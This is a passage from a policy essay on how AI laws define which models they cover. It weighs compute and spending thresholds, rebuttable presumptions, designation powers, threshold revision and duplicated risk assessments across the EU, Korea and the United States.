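A presumption that providers can rebut, like the EU's compute threshold, lets a legislator set a low threshold without making the classification final for every model that exceeds it. Suppose 40 models exceed a low threshold, and ten of them are dangerous enough to regulate. If a higher threshold covers only 12 models, including seven of those ten, it misses three dangerous models. The low threshold catches all ten, but the regulator may have to consider arguments from the providers of the other 30.

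Putting the burden of proof on providers makes sense because they have the test results. But they also supply the compute figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU, the United States and the UK have no independent technical way to check those figures. A regulator that relies on a presumption therefore needs the power to inspect a provider's records.

A model below the threshold can still be dangerous, but the presumption doesn't cover it, so someone must be able to designate it. The Commission can do this under Annex XIII, whereas Korea's minister confirms whether a system is high-impact only when a company asks. 안 reports that a Korean bill would let the state designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety.

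The power to designate can be abused if its criteria are vague or secret. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the US advocacy group ARI, alleges that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, developers can't know in advance what would make a model acceptable. In a fair system, the regulator would publish its criteria, give the provider reasons and allow an appeal, but it might not have time for this before an open-weight release.

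Legislators also have to decide who can change the thresholds. The EU lets the Commission amend its compute threshold by delegated act, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, as the Center for Data Innovation notes. Korea's Act leaves the figure to a government decree, which the law firm Baker Botts describes as part of a package of subordinate rules that clarify the Act's scope and thresholds. A regulator that can act alone can change a threshold faster, but companies may challenge its decisions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses how changes in American administrative law affect an agency's freedom to define the term.

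Frequent revision matters most for a threshold that tracks one dangerous capability. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a threshold revised every six months would be at most about 2.4 times too high, while one revised every year could be six times too high. Developers plan large training runs months ahead, so a new threshold should perhaps apply only to runs that start after it is published. That would give developers certainty but delay the correction further.

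A relative definition would not need revision as models improve. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is at most a year behind the state of the art. But developers can't apply this definition with confidence until they have trained and tested the model. Older models also drop out of the tier even if they are still dangerous, as they do under the EU's relative definition.

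### What duplication costs

When rules use several triggers, one company can be in several tiers. The Korean law firm Shin & Kim gives the example of a company that develops generative AI and also uses it to screen loans. The company is both a developer and a deployer, and it provides both generative and high-impact AI, so it can have the duties that come with each of these categories.

The provider of a general assistant in the EU may likewise need one risk assessment for the model, another under the Digital Services Act and a third for personal data. It may also need risk management for hiring and other listed uses if the Commission keeps paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines.

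Suppose each of these four assessments takes 500 hours, including 300 to describe the same product, its data and its tests. Done separately, they take 2,000 hours. If all four regulators accepted a common description, the total would fall to 1,100. The saving is trivial for a company with 100 million users, but it might matter to a small one. Inconsistent definitions can add more work than repeated descriptions do, because the provider may have to count its users or its compute in several ways.

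Legislators can reduce duplication without giving up a trigger. Korea's Act treats a company that has taken equivalent measures, as defined by decree, as having met the duties for high-impact AI. The amended EU Act requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where equivalent requirements in product law can replace AI duties for certain regulated products. This works only if the measures are equivalent. For example, a good assessment of how an assistant handles personal data is not evidence that it refuses to write attack code.

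### The case for one simple trigger

Each new trigger adds a boundary that companies will dispute and officials will have to enforce. Some critics prefer one trigger that everybody understands. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank, argues in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that Korea should drop its revenue and user thresholds for foreign companies and make a system's high-impact status the only trigger for oversight, because a company's size or location doesn't show how risky its system is.

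That criticism would be stronger if the user threshold triggered heavy duties, but Korea uses it only to require a local representative. A foreign service with a million users can be hard to reach whether or not its AI is high-impact. ITIF's proposal would also leave out a frontier model with no listed use.

The usual argument for a single compute threshold is that it concentrates the regulatory burden on a few companies. Caputo (2025) explains that regulators could track which developers were scaling up training, predict roughly how capable the next models would be, and keep the burden on the large firms best able to bear it. But Caputo saw evidence in early 2025 that progress through scaling up training was coming to an end. Ball and Ramakrishnan want to concentrate the burden in a similar way by using spending as the trigger, partly because governments have so few officials who understand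 frontier AI. A regulator with 20 such officials may do better applying one rule to five companies than four rules to 500.

These arguments support simplicity, but they lead to three different triggers because they address different risks. A single trigger makes sense for a law with a narrow purpose, such as preventing AI-assisted attacks, if other laws cover hiring and children's services. A spending threshold could then cover most of the relevant models, and regulators could have the power to designate a dangerous model from a smaller developer. If the same law also has to protect job applicants and lonely teenagers, it needs more than one trigger, because how much a developer spends doesn't show how its products affect them.
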